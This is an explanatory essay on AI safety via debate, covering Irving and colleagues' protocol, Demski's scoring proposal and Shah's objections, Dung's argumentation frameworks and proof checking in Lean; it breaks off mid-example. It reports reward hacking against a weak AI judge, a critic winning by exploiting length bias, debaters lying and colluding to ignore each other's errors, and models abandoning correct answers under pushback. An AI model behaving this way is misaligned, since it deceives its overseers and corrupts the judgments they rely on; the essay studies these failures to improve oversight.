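# Could an AI system counter every argument put to it, and what would that mean for oversight by debate?

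## What is the worry, and what is oversight by debate?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can argue for almost any position a user names. That ability matters for public argument and for an AI safety proposal called debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a person or a weaker AI system decides who won. If a capable enough system could counter every argument, the verdict might reflect only skill at arguing.

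Joe Weisenthal, a Bloomberg journalist, expressed the public version of the worry in 2026, when he wrote that a language model's ability to assemble a "cogent-sounding argument in favor of virtually any position" had left him cynical about human debate, which he called "(almost) all a game wholly sealed inside language itself". Jerusalem Demsas answered him in The Argument's *Who is arguing for?*. She granted that a model can produce such a case, but only "in a vacuum", before anyone has opposed it. Debate exists to test arguments against the best available counter-arguments, in front of an audience that can compare the two. Demsas had debated in college, where each team addresses the judge and doesn't expect its opponents to give in.

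The complaint is older than chatbots. Current Affairs' *You Can Make An Argument For Anything* (2018) said of human writers that some defence is always available, and that a very weak one can sound strong. One of The Argument's readers replied to Demsas that hiding a flaw behind smooth prose used to be a rare skill, and now everybody has a machine that does it on demand. Demsas answered that if everybody has the machine, polish gives nobody an advantage and the outcome depends on the arguments themselves. Another objection in the same discussion seems harder to answer. Two smooth essays with opposite conclusions may not address each other's arguments, so the reader never finds the point where they conflict. Demsas's reply works only if something forces each side to address the other's arguments and the audience can tell which side came off worse. Oversight by debate is an attempt to arrange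 both conditions.

### Why oversight might need a debate

People can supervise some AI systems by showing them what to do. For other tasks, such as a robot doing a backflip, they cannot demonstrate the task but can recognise success. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) concerns harder tasks, where a person can do neither and may miss a flaw in an answer even after reading the explanation. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be mistaken and need criticism in turn, with no obvious stopping point short of a full debate.

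Scalable oversight means methods by which people or weaker AI systems supervise systems whose work they cannot check unaided. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) argues that such methods have a practical use because a developer might naturally use each generation of models to train the next. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge assigns the rewards. The researchers tried this at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge and no opponent. The model in training learned which wrong answers the judge would accept, so its rewards kept rising while the share of its answers that were right fell after an early peak.

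### The rules of the game

In the simplest version of debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge then reads the exchange and picks the winner. The judge might be told to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. Training rewards each debater for winning, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

In Kenton and colleagues' version, one copy of a model writes a solution, another copy criticises it, and the judge votes eight times. If six votes favour the solution, its writer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, and training pushes the model towards whatever scored well. The debate is mostly a training device. Afterwards, as Irving and colleagues note, a user can take the opening answer and skip the debate. Training against an opponent able to expose bad answers is meant to teach the system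 to give good ones.

The board game Go illustrates the idea behind debate. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any novice, is good. But the novice can have a second copy of AlphaZero play against the first from that point on, then count the score when the game ends.

This carries over to arguments only if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They present this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. An idealised mathematical version of the game gives the claim some support, but a theorem about perfect players is weak evidence of how well particular people will judge particular models.

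The debaters choose their own answers and may both choose the same one, so neither has to lie. But in experiments, researchers usually assign the sides. The debater defending the correct answer is then called honest and the one defending a wrong answer dishonest, whatever their motives. Debaters should also be about equally strong, since a much stronger one might tell lies that the other cannot refute. The easy way to do this is to use the same model on both sides.

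Finally, a debater needs to refute only one of its opponent's points to win. In competitive debating between people, a team is penalised for leaving a point unanswered. Under the 2018 rules, a system that deals well with nine objections and badly with the tenth should lose, which is a much harsher standard than always having something to say. Judges may not apply that standard, though. Irving and colleagues suspected that people would find it unintuitive, and that a judge moved by one emotionally convincing point might go on believing it after the opponent had shown another point to be misleading.

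### A holiday debate

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which seems to rule Bali out. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks, which makes Bali possible again.

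A defeater is a reply that, if it stands, leads the judge to reject the argument it answers. Alice's remark about the passport is a defeater, and so is Bob's remark about the expedited service. Alice's remark was enough to win only until Bob mentioned the faster service.

The judge should therefore not stop the debate when the answer looks clear, because it looked clear after "Bali" and then clear the other way after "passport". In Irving and colleagues' account, the debate ends when one debater resigns because they no longer expect any further statement to change the judge's mind. Alice also loses if she changes her answer, for example from Alaska to Hawaii, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

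Irving and Amanda Askell retold the example in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) and added some exchanges that could have happened but didn't. Alice's side could have objected that Bali is too hot, and Bob's side would have replied that this traveller prefers too hot to too cold. If Alice's side had then said that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, Bob's would have pointed out that it is January. One debate follows a single path through this large tree of possible exchanges. That path is still evidence about the whole tree, because a skilled debater would have taken a better path if there had been one.

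This inference depends on how well the debaters can predict which lines of argument will win. If they cannot, they will miss important ones and the answers will get worse. Alice did not play well, because a strong debater would have foreseen the expedited service and not relied on passports at all.

### Four claims inside one worry

The holiday debate can also make a sceptic's case. The judge's opinion flipped with every reply, and Bob won because he had one more reply than Alice. What if a debater never ran out? That thought contains at least four claims:

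- The system always has a reply.
- The system never stops.
- Its arguments are too long to check.
- Its arguments persuade people whether or not they are true.

A person can hold any one of these worries without the others, and each needs a different answer. A limit on the number of statements will stop a debate from going on forever, but it won't help a judge who falls for confident prose. A judge who can tell good arguments from bad ones may still be unable to follow a thousand-page proof.

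The claim that the system always has a reply is true but not very interesting if it only means that the system can produce more text, since any chatbot can do that, and so can most people. The stronger claim is that it always has a defeater, meaning that for every argument anyone could make, including a sound argument for a true conclusion, it can find something that convinces the judge the argument fails. Weisenthal's observation doesn't show this, because he was describing opening cases, which haven't yet been challenged. Whether a system with a defeater for everything could exist is partly a question of logic and partly a question about the judge.

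Replying without end is different from countering every argument, and it takes no great ability. Sloan (2025), in *Words without worlds*, quotes Dave Friedman, who had two language models debate a question and watched the exchange go in circles until it reminded him of *Waiting for Godot*. The models kept replying after they had run out of anything to say. The remedy is mostly in the rules, and the 2018 game limits the number of statements partly for this reason. A limit guarantees a verdict but not a correct one, so Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion at several points in the debate. If each new statement still changes that opinion at the end, the method is not working.

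A single argument can also be too long for a judge to assess. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never seen. One debater names the lemma that contains the first mistake, the other defends it, and they keep narrowing the dispute until one small inference remains that the judge can check. This requires somebody to be able to locate the mistake. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen and colleagues, describes a problem that Barnes and Christiano identified in 2020: the side defending a wrong answer can make an argument so long and complicated that the other side has no short, simple rebuttal. Even a careful and unbiased judge faces this problem. Stricter length limits may make it worse, since the honest debater needs room to refute the argument.

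Persuasion depends on the audience as much as on the argument. A false argument may be short and easy to check and still win because the judge likes how it sounds. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found no consistent advantage for the truth when models argued for or against conspiracy theories. AI judges also have biases. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, which had no word limit, the critic's replies grew much longer and it soon won almost every time. Although the winning replies were long, this case belongs under persuasion because the critic won by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. Capping critiques at 150 words or fewer fixed the problem but also cut off detail that might have helped.

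Irving and colleagues conceded in 2018 that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. One idea was to reward both debaters when both are honest. But nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward, and two debaters with a shared interest could agree on consistent lies. So the main safeguard is still an opponent rewarded for exposing lies.

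### Arguing with one system and judging two

People who imagine an AI system that cannot lose an argument tend to imagine arguing against it themselves. That is a poor way to find out who is right, whoever wins. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers took climate questions that 15 models had answered correctly and pushed back. All 15 gave up a significant share of their correct answers, most of them at the first objection. Illingworth tried similar pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations, and only one of the three gave way. So at least some current systems give in too easily, which is the opposite of the fault Weisenthal's complaint might suggest, and a user who wins an argument with one of them has not learned much about the climate.

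Ordinary chatbot use is a form of what researchers call consultancy, in which one AI system argues to a judge with no opponent. The user is the judge, and has to find any flaws alone in an argument they perhaps could not have written. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out what the user can still do. The paper recommends counting a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model responds. Suppose a model states that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random and checks it against fixed records. If there is a conflict, the check fails with probability at least 1/J, however eloquent the model is. But with 50 requirements and one conflict, that chance may be only 2% per check, and many claims do not break down into requirements.

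In theory, debate makes the judge's job easier, because an opponent about as capable as the speaker looks for flaws and the judge only has to decide whether they are real. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a single consultant on little-known developments in science and technology. The study was designed so that about half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but showed no real change with a single consultant, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The difference favours debate, but the judges were choosing between two statements, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

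## Can a system be built that always has a reply?

Whether a system can always reply depends on what counts as a reply. A program that answers everything with "why?" always has one. If replies must be relevant and plausible, the question is empirical. Recent AI debaters do well by that standard, though the evidence comes mostly from AI judges. A sound refutation is a much higher standard, because its premises must be true and its conclusion must follow from them. No system can soundly refute a true claim, however much computing power it has.

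### Refusing to be convinced

A person can accept every premise of a valid argument and still not accept the conclusion. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a dialogue from 1895, took an example from Euclid:

- A: Things that equal the same thing equal each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle equal the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides equal each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z follows from them, and he asks Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant one more statement, C, which is that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C, but he hasn't yet granted that A, B and C together lead to Z. So Achilles adds D, which is that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D as well, and they move on to E. Months later, by the Tortoise's count, they have reached a thousand and one steps, with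 several million to come.

Achilles goes wrong by writing the rule down as another premise. A premise is a statement, while a rule of inference permits us to derive a new statement from others, and listing statements is not the same as drawing a conclusion from them. Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* gives the usual lesson that a system of logic needs explicit rules of inference as well as axioms. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, concluded that learning to infer is learning to do something, not only learning which statements follow from which.

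The Tortoise never says that Z is false or offers a reason to doubt it. He just doesn't concede, and the two sides of the triangle are equal the whole time. His replies would be defeaters only for a judge who was also unable to draw a simple inference. (Carroll's own readers did not keep the argument going. According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, nobody replied to it in his lifetime, though it is now a classic.)

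Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes a more general claim in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (Read the Sequences): he expects that for any argument, at least one possible mind rejects it. A statement about every mind that a trillion bits could specify has about two to the trillionth power chances to be false. This count makes his claim likely but doesn't prove it. His physical version comes closer to a proof. Suppose that in some mind, accepting an argument consists of a transistor putting out +3 volts at a certain moment. An engineer could build a nearly identical mind with an extra part that switches the output to −3 volts. In Yudkowsky's words, "compulsion is not a property of arguments; it is a property of minds", so nothing in the argument can prevent this change.

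The mind that rejects the argument need not be obviously broken. Yudkowsky imagines two reasoners who both follow Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. Both see four red balls and one white ball drawn from a barrel. One puts the chance that the next ball is red at 5/7. The other, who started with a different belief about the barrel, puts it at 2/7. Perhaps neither can persuade the other, but the barrel still has particular contents, and a few hundred more draws would probably show which reasoner had the better estimate.

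The claim also works in reverse, since an engineer could build a mind that accepts any given argument, or one that always believes whoever spoke last. If the second mind is the judge, any reply defeats the argument before it. So whether a system can answer every argument depends on who is judging.

The ancient sceptics made a practice of answering every argument. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek physician of about the second century AD, described scepticism as an ability to set arguments against each other until they seem equally convincing, and then suspend judgment. He also gave sceptics a reply to arguments they could not answer. They could say that before the founder of their opponent's school was born, nobody could see that its doctrine was sound, although the opponent believes it was sound all along. In the same way, a sound argument against the doctrine might already exist without anyone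 having found it.

That reply works against any doctrine, including the opposite one, so it gives a judge no reason to favor either side. Sextus used "equal" to mean equally convincing, and he was reporting how arguments had struck him so far, not stating a law about all arguments. Such a law seems false, since most people who follow Euclid's proof do not find the case against it equally convincing.

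The sceptics also left a general method of objecting, traditionally credited to the philosopher Agrippa. The objector asks for a reason for any claim, then for a reason for that reason. The answers go on forever, return to something already used, or stop at a bare assumption. Many philosophers now call this the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron who said he had pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. If Bob says that the expedited passport service takes two weeks, Alice can ask how he knows, then why anybody should trust the passport office's website, and so on. She will never run out of questions, but none of them is evidence that the passport will be late, and Bob can question her case for Alaska in the same way.

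The trilemma does show that no justification will satisfy somebody who grants no starting point. Yudkowsky answers that a mind without any assumptions would be a rock, not an ideally impartial philosopher. Any judge who can reach a verdict already believes some things, and a debater's chain of reasons can stop at one of them. If the judge's beliefs are wrong, the verdict may be wrong too, but that is a problem with the particular judge.

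### Finding a plausible reply

A debate in front of a competent judge needs better replies than "why?". The best-known early attempt to automate such replies was IBM's Project Debater, which took about seven years to develop. Amer interviewed Noam Slonim, one of its creators, in *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*. The system searched about 400 million newspaper articles for short passages that were relevant, argumentative and on its side. It could also reuse thousands of general arguments that experts had written. For example, opponents of a ban can often argue that it will create a black market. That argument works for alcohol and the organ trade but, as Slonim pointed out, not for internet cookies, so the system had to work out when a general argument applied.

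Slonim called rebuttal the most challenging part. The system mostly predicted what its opponent might argue, listened for those arguments, and responded to the ones it heard. This can work because people debating a motion tend to make the same points, but it presumably works less well on a point that nobody foresaw. In 2019 Project Debater lost to Harish Natarajan, an expert debater, in front of an audience in San Francisco. It did better in another debate about telemedicine, where it changed the stance of nine people. Slonim rated its average results across 80 topics as somewhat below those of expert human debaters.

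Later systems also reused old arguments, but used language models to do it. In *R-Debater* (Li and Li, 2025), a model looked up past debate moves and adapted them to what the opponent had just argued. On 32 debates, the system scored higher than other language-model systems, and 20 experienced debaters also rated it well for consistency and use of evidence.

*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, a system that takes on the harder task of American policy debate. In this school and college contest, an affirmative team proposes a plan and a negative team attacks it, over eight speeches with cross-examination. Human debaters prepare using "cards", each containing a quotation from a published source, a citation and a one-line summary of what the quotation is meant to support. DeepDebater has a database of more than three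 million cards from real tournaments.

For each part of a speech, a small team of AI agents drafts an argument, searches the cards, picks the best evidence and criticises the result. The team repeats this until a reviewing agent approves the result or the allotted rounds run out. On the affirmative side, different teams find evidence that a problem exists, that nobody is solving it, and that the plan would solve it. On the negative side, the system prepares several attacks at once. It can argue that the plan would cause a new disaster, that a different plan would be better, that the plan falls outside the topic, or that its philosophical assumptions are objectionable. The last two objections can be made against almost any plan, which helps explain why the negative side always has a reply. The agents writing each later speech receive the whole transcript so far, and a rebuttal must respond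 to every argument in the preceding speech.

Roush and colleagues gave five debate coaches six unlabelled arguments for a plan, three by DeepDebater and three by people. Each coach had more than ten years' experience. On a five-point scale, they rated DeepDebater's arguments 4.32 for quality against 3.65 for the human ones, and 4.45 against 3.98 for factual accuracy. The researchers also ran 20 simulated rounds against opening speeches written by people. An AI judge, Google's Gemini, gave DeepDebater nine wins out of ten as the negative and eight out of ten as the affirmative. Claude and GPT-4.1, judging the same transcripts, gave it win rates of 80% and 83%, though 83% of 20 rounds is not a whole number.

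I would not read too much into the 85% overall win rate, because six arguments and 20 rounds are small samples. The human side was also a prewritten speech, so no one could come up with new arguments when the system replied. The Gemini judge often praised the density of the evidence and the line-by-line refutation, and Kenton and colleagues' AI judge was swayed by length alone. But DeepDebater ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and far stronger models are available as of late 2026. It seems fairly safe to conclude that current systems can find a relevant, plausible reply to most arguments about public policy. However, the debate motions have no known right answers, so the wins don't show how often a system could make a plausible case against something true.

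### Refuting something true

A true claim has no sound refutation. A sound refutation would have true premises, and its conclusion would follow from them, so the claim would have to be false. But a claim cannot be both true and false, so even an unlimited search would not find a sound refutation of a true claim.

This result protects true claims, but not the arguments people give for them. Alice's argument about the passport was bad whether or not Alaska was the better destination, and Bob was right to attack it. The result also does little to help a judge who cannot tell a sound refutation from one that only looks sound. Mathematicians have a way to tell them apart.

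A formal system has an exact language, a list of axioms and fixed rules of inference. A proof in the system is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. A proof checker is a program that rejects the list if any line breaks the rules. The Tortoise's tactic has no effect here because the rules are built into the checker, and nobody has to agree to them again at every line. How persuasive the proof sounds doesn't affect the result either.

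If the axioms are true and the rules never lead from truth to falsehood, every line of a proof is true, so a false statement has no proof. Consistency, meaning that the system never proves both a statement and its negation, is a weaker condition, since a consistent system can have a false axiom. But it still guarantees that no one can prove the negation of a statement that has been proved. Even an arguer with unlimited computing power who tried every possible list of statements would never find a counter-proof that the checker accepts.

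In November 2026, AI systems settled a famous conjecture this way. It concerns two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, the two formulas have many more terms but still differ only in their signs. Computers can compute the determinant quickly, but the best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ steps for a grid with n rows. The conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is in effect that no fast method for the permanent uses only additions and multiplications. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains the result in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

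Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs on the same day, Anthropic first. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3), for some positive constant c. This is faster than any polynomial, because nᵏ is 2 to the power k(log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log n.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and comes with roughly 73,000 lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, so the checking did not depend on a mathematician reading all of it. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the Lean versions certify both companies' proofs to a much higher standard than journals normally require.

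Scott Aaronson, also a complexity theorist, still expects people to deny that AI solved the problem, perhaps by seizing on an unused piece of Lean code. He would listen to an expert with a real technical objection, but says "my patience for arguing with the flat-earthers is at an end". The deniers may well keep replying for years, but their replies won't make the permanent any easier to compute.

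A well-informed critic could still ask whether the computer checked the right thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem. A line of Lean says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false and a proof of the real theorem would not prove it. The month before, OpenAI had released 290 papers with accompanying Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Lean has also had a soundness bug, the kind of fault that could let a false proof through.

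People can deal with these doubts one at a time. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers did so within about a day when Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the hypothesis in November 2026. Experts had already vetted the formal statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved that exact statement, and several checkers accepted the proof. Two of the checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound.

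*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the main theorems depend on only three axioms, all standard. A follower of Agrippa would correctly say that the chain of reasons has stopped at a bare assumption. But anyone who disputes the theorem now has to dispute those axioms, the definitions or the checkers, and can't just claim that there is an error somewhere in the 17 million lines.

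### Why most disputes have no checker

Few of the questions people argue about could be formalized in Lean. They would first have to be stated exactly, which is hard even in mathematics. Buzzard notes that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, took more than 10,000 lines of code on top of the standard library. Nobody has definitions of "a better holiday" or "a fair tax" that both sides would accept. Even then, a checker could confirm only that Bob's conclusion follows if the expedited passport takes two weeks, and somebody would still have to find out whether it does.

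Unlike a proof, an ordinary argument can also be overturned by new information. If Z follows from A and B, it follows from A, B and anything else, so no later discovery can undo a valid proof from true premises. The judge in the holiday debate was weighing evidence, so it was reasonable to rule out Bali and then reconsider after learning more.

A true statement can even count against a true claim. Suppose a judge is 90% confident in a true claim, which means odds of 9 to 1. A debater then reports a genuine observation that is ten times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The odds fall to 9 to 10, and the judge's confidence falls to about 47%, even though the debater hasn't lied and the judge has reasoned correctly. The observation doesn't establish that the claim is false, so it isn't a sound refutation, but it could still change the verdict. Outside mathematics, then, the fact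 that true claims have no sound refutations is much less reassuring than it sounds.

Even mathematics has questions that no checker can settle yet, and some that a given system never will. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with checkable proofs and enough arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. The P versus NP problem is still open, though it may not be one of those statements. The question is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. VP ≠ VNP is its algebraic counterpart. Fortnow's post explains that the new theorem does not supply a technique for resolving P versus NP.

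Experts still have to weigh evidence on P versus NP. Aaronson was 97% confident that P and NP are different. He dropped to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture that would have implied P ≠ NP, then rose to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP.

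## Does the side that always has another reply win the debate?

When no proof checker can settle a dispute, a judge has to. The judge in the holiday debate changed their mind after every reply. With a judge like that, the side with the last word wins, because nobody can reply to it before the judgment.

Suppose two debaters take turns, and each reply convinces the judge that the one before it fails. The last speaker then wins regardless of the truth, so the second debater wins if the limit is six statements and the first wins if it is seven. Ending the debate at random doesn't help much. If it stops after each statement with probability p, the debater about to speak will get the last word with probability 1/(2 − p), which is about 53% when p is 10%. So a debater who has run out of honest replies, and would otherwise certainly lose, can win about half the time by making something up.

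Real judges are presumably less easily swayed, but speaking second does seem to help. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four language models debate 145 moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, with a weaker model as judge. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge significantly favoured the second one. That debater had the last word but also read the opponent's argument in each round before writing its own, so the last word may not fully explain the bias. Replies may also matter less than this simple model implies. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% when neither side saw the other's arguments.

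### Does every bad argument have an answer?

The last word would matter less if liars ran out of convincing replies and honest debaters did not. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, explored what this would require in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. He started from Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if an outcome would violate a person's values, there is always some way to explain to that person why. Such an explanation is a defeater for any plan that leads to the outcome. So if an AI system recommends a terrible plan that looks good, somebody could say something that would put the person off it.

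Demski argued that rewarding a second system whenever it talks the person out of a plan would fail to train it to find these explanations, because the reward depends only on whether the person is convinced, and the person can't independently tell a real defeater from a fake one. With enough training, the system would learn to argue people out of almost anything, including good plans, so a successful objection would no longer be evidence that the plan is bad.

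Demski therefore made a further assumption, that defeaters have defeaters. If an argument is bad, some explanation of why it is bad, called a defeater, would convince the judge. If somebody answers that explanation with another bad argument, the new argument has a defeater too, and so on at every level. His main reason was that it is hard to see what it would mean for an argument to be bad in a way that nobody could describe.

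I don't find this reason very strong, and one of his commenters identified a gap in it. Even if a debater describes the flaw, the judge still has to see that the description fits the argument. A physicist might explain exactly what is wrong with an argument about quantum mechanics, and a lay judge might still not understand. The assumption also leaves open whether good arguments have convincing defeaters, which was the most important question in the discussion that followed.

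### Scoring each reply

Since only the final verdict counts under the 2018 rules, a debater who is losing has no reason to concede. Demski proposed that the judge score each reply as it comes, as if nobody will answer it. If a reply seems to defeat the previous argument, its author gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing gets 0. The debate may stop at random after any turn.

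In his example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill they found. The first system suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may soon have to move to a flat that bans pets, and suggests taking donuts to work instead. The judge agrees, so the second system gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first replies that a friend, Sally, would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. The judge agrees again, and the second system concedes. Both finish on −1, so the first system would have done better with a proposal that nobody could attack.

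Why should the loser of an exchange lose 2 points when the winner gains only 1? Consider a debater who has no honest answer to the opponent's latest argument. Conceding leaves their score where it is. A false reply that convinces the judge earns 1 point. The debate then ends with probability p, and they keep the point. Otherwise it continues, and the opponent refutes the false reply with probability q. If a refuted debater loses L points, the expected gain from lying is:

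1 − L × q(1 − p)

With a penalty of 1, the gain from lying is 1 − q(1 − p). Since q is at most 1, lying beats conceding whenever p is above 0, however good the opponent is. With a penalty of 2, the gain is 1 − 2q(1 − p), so lying beats conceding only if q(1 − p) is below one half. If p is 10% and the opponent refutes 90% of lies, a lie gains 0.19 points on average under the smaller penalty and loses 0.62 under the larger one. But if the opponent refutes only half of all lies, a lie gains 0.10 points even under the larger penalty.

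Raising the penalty further would deter more lies, but it would also deter honest objections. Suppose a debater could truthfully refute a lie, but the liar would then have probability r of finding a false comeback that fools the judge. The same formula applies with r in place of q, so objecting pays only if r(1 − p) is below 1/L. Honesty therefore pays in both situations only if 1/L lies between r(1 − p) and q(1 − p). With a penalty of 2 and a debate that rarely stops early, opponents must refute more than half of all lies, and false comebacks must succeed less than half the time. Demski called the limit on false comebacks "a pretty high bar", since it has to hold in every case.

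The formula accounts for only the next reply. A debater whose lie has failed can lie again, and an opponent who expects this may not bother to refute the first lie. In the extreme case, every reply convinces the judge and both debaters keep going. If p is 10% in that case, a debater about to speak can expect to gain about 0.5 points under a penalty of 1, so neither has a reason to stop. Under a penalty of 2, the same debater can expect to lose about 4.2 points, so the best response to an opponent who never gives up is to concede at once, even if the opponent is wrong.

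Vojtech Kovařík had already warned against scoring of this general kind in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (2020). In his example, a debater notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but with a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should point out the flaw if a confused judge means a draw, but if it means that both sides lose, the debater does better to keep quiet, and the judge doesn't hear about the flaw.

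Demski's scoring does not penalise confusion, but a milder version of the problem remains. Each successful refutation lowers the two debaters' combined score by 1 point, so together they do best by ignoring each other's mistakes. Debates between honest debaters would also be short, because an honest debater concedes immediately after hearing a good answer. A developer who saw many very short debates could not tell whether the debaters were being honest or ignoring each other's mistakes.

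Researchers don't always let debaters concede. In their 2026 comparison of debate with a single consultant, Carro and colleagues told the debaters to defend their assigned statements to the end, so the study did not test whether a debater with a bad case would give up.

### What if honest arguments have convincing answers too?

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued with Demski at length about the proposal in the comments under Demski's post. Demski wanted special scoring because a liar might otherwise keep replying forever. Shah pointed out that if a liar can do that, debate has a much bigger problem than its scoring.

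In the worst case, every argument, including every honest one, has a reply that convinces the judge. Shah argued that no score based on the judge's verdicts can then make honesty the only equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by being the only one to change. The scores depend on the judge's reactions, which don't distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones, so any strategy the debaters settle on has an equivalent that is dishonest at least some of the time. Shah expected that either the first debater would say something and the second would concede, or both would keep replying and whoever replied last would win. In the calculation above, a penalty of 2 produces the first outcome and a penalty of 1 produces the second.

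In that case Demski's scoring might even make things worse. The first debater could open with a lie, and the second might be able to expose it but would stay silent for fear of losing 2 points to a false reply. Demski agreed that this was "really bad".

Shah's good case requires chains of replies to end before the debate does. In that case, every dishonest argument has a defeater, and the honest debater eventually makes a statement that has no convincing false reply. If that happens within the limit on statements, it doesn't matter who speaks last, because the liar's remaining turns won't change the judge's mind. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, and win-or-lose scoring is enough. If most chains end but some do not, honesty is usually the better strategy, though a dishonest one will sometimes do just as well.

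A debater defending the worse answer might still lie, since it would lose by conceding anyway. Shah was not very worried about this, because the honest debater still wins and a user can take the winning answer. Demski thought it made the honest outcome fragile. If a losing debater faces no extra penalty for lying and opponents occasionally miss a refutation, training will tend to favour debaters that lie rather than concede.

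A chain of arguments can also be endless when the question is easy. In another of Demski's examples, a judge asks what 2 + 2 is. The honest debater says 4 and breaks the sum into smaller ones that the judge can check. The opponent says 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. If somebody challenges 2 + 3 = 6, the opponent can say that 2 + 4 is 7, and so on. Each inference is valid, but its premise is always false. A judge would notice this with small numbers but perhaps not with a hard calculation. The honest argument is short, but the judge reaches the end of it only if the rules stop the opponent from moving the debate to the endless one.

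Other chains of replies end too late to be useful. One commenter imagined a debate that opens with a ten-minute argument, where each reply takes twice as long as the statement before it because it has to explain away everything said so far. The first six statements would take ten and a half hours.

Even when chains of argument end, debate cannot find every true answer. Shah had argued that Demski's assumption would give every correct answer a supporting argument that a person could check piece by piece. Demski replied with the example of what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. Suppose it was fish, but no evidence survives. A debater who says "fish" is right, but the opponent can fairly point out that the debater has no argument for it, so the best answer available is that nobody knows.

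Shah eventually accepted that the assumption does not seem to imply what he had said it did, and Demski added a note to his post saying that he had not given much of an argument for preferring his scoring.

### Judging all the arguments together

A judge can also ignore the order in which people spoke and look at which arguments survive. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) developed a mathematical theory for doing this. He began from the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best" and tried to define precisely what it means for an argument to survive every attack.

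An argumentation framework, in Dung's sense, is a set of arguments together with a list of which ones attack which. The content of the arguments plays no further role. An argument is acceptable relative to a set of arguments if members of that set attack each of the argument's attackers. A cautious judge can start by accepting the arguments that nothing attacks. The judge then adds any argument that is acceptable relative to those already accepted, and repeats this step until nothing more can be added. Dung called the resulting set the grounded extension. The judge rejects whatever an accepted argument attacks, and any other argument stays undecided.

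Here is the holiday debate with one extra argument, D:

- A: Go to Bali, because it is warm.
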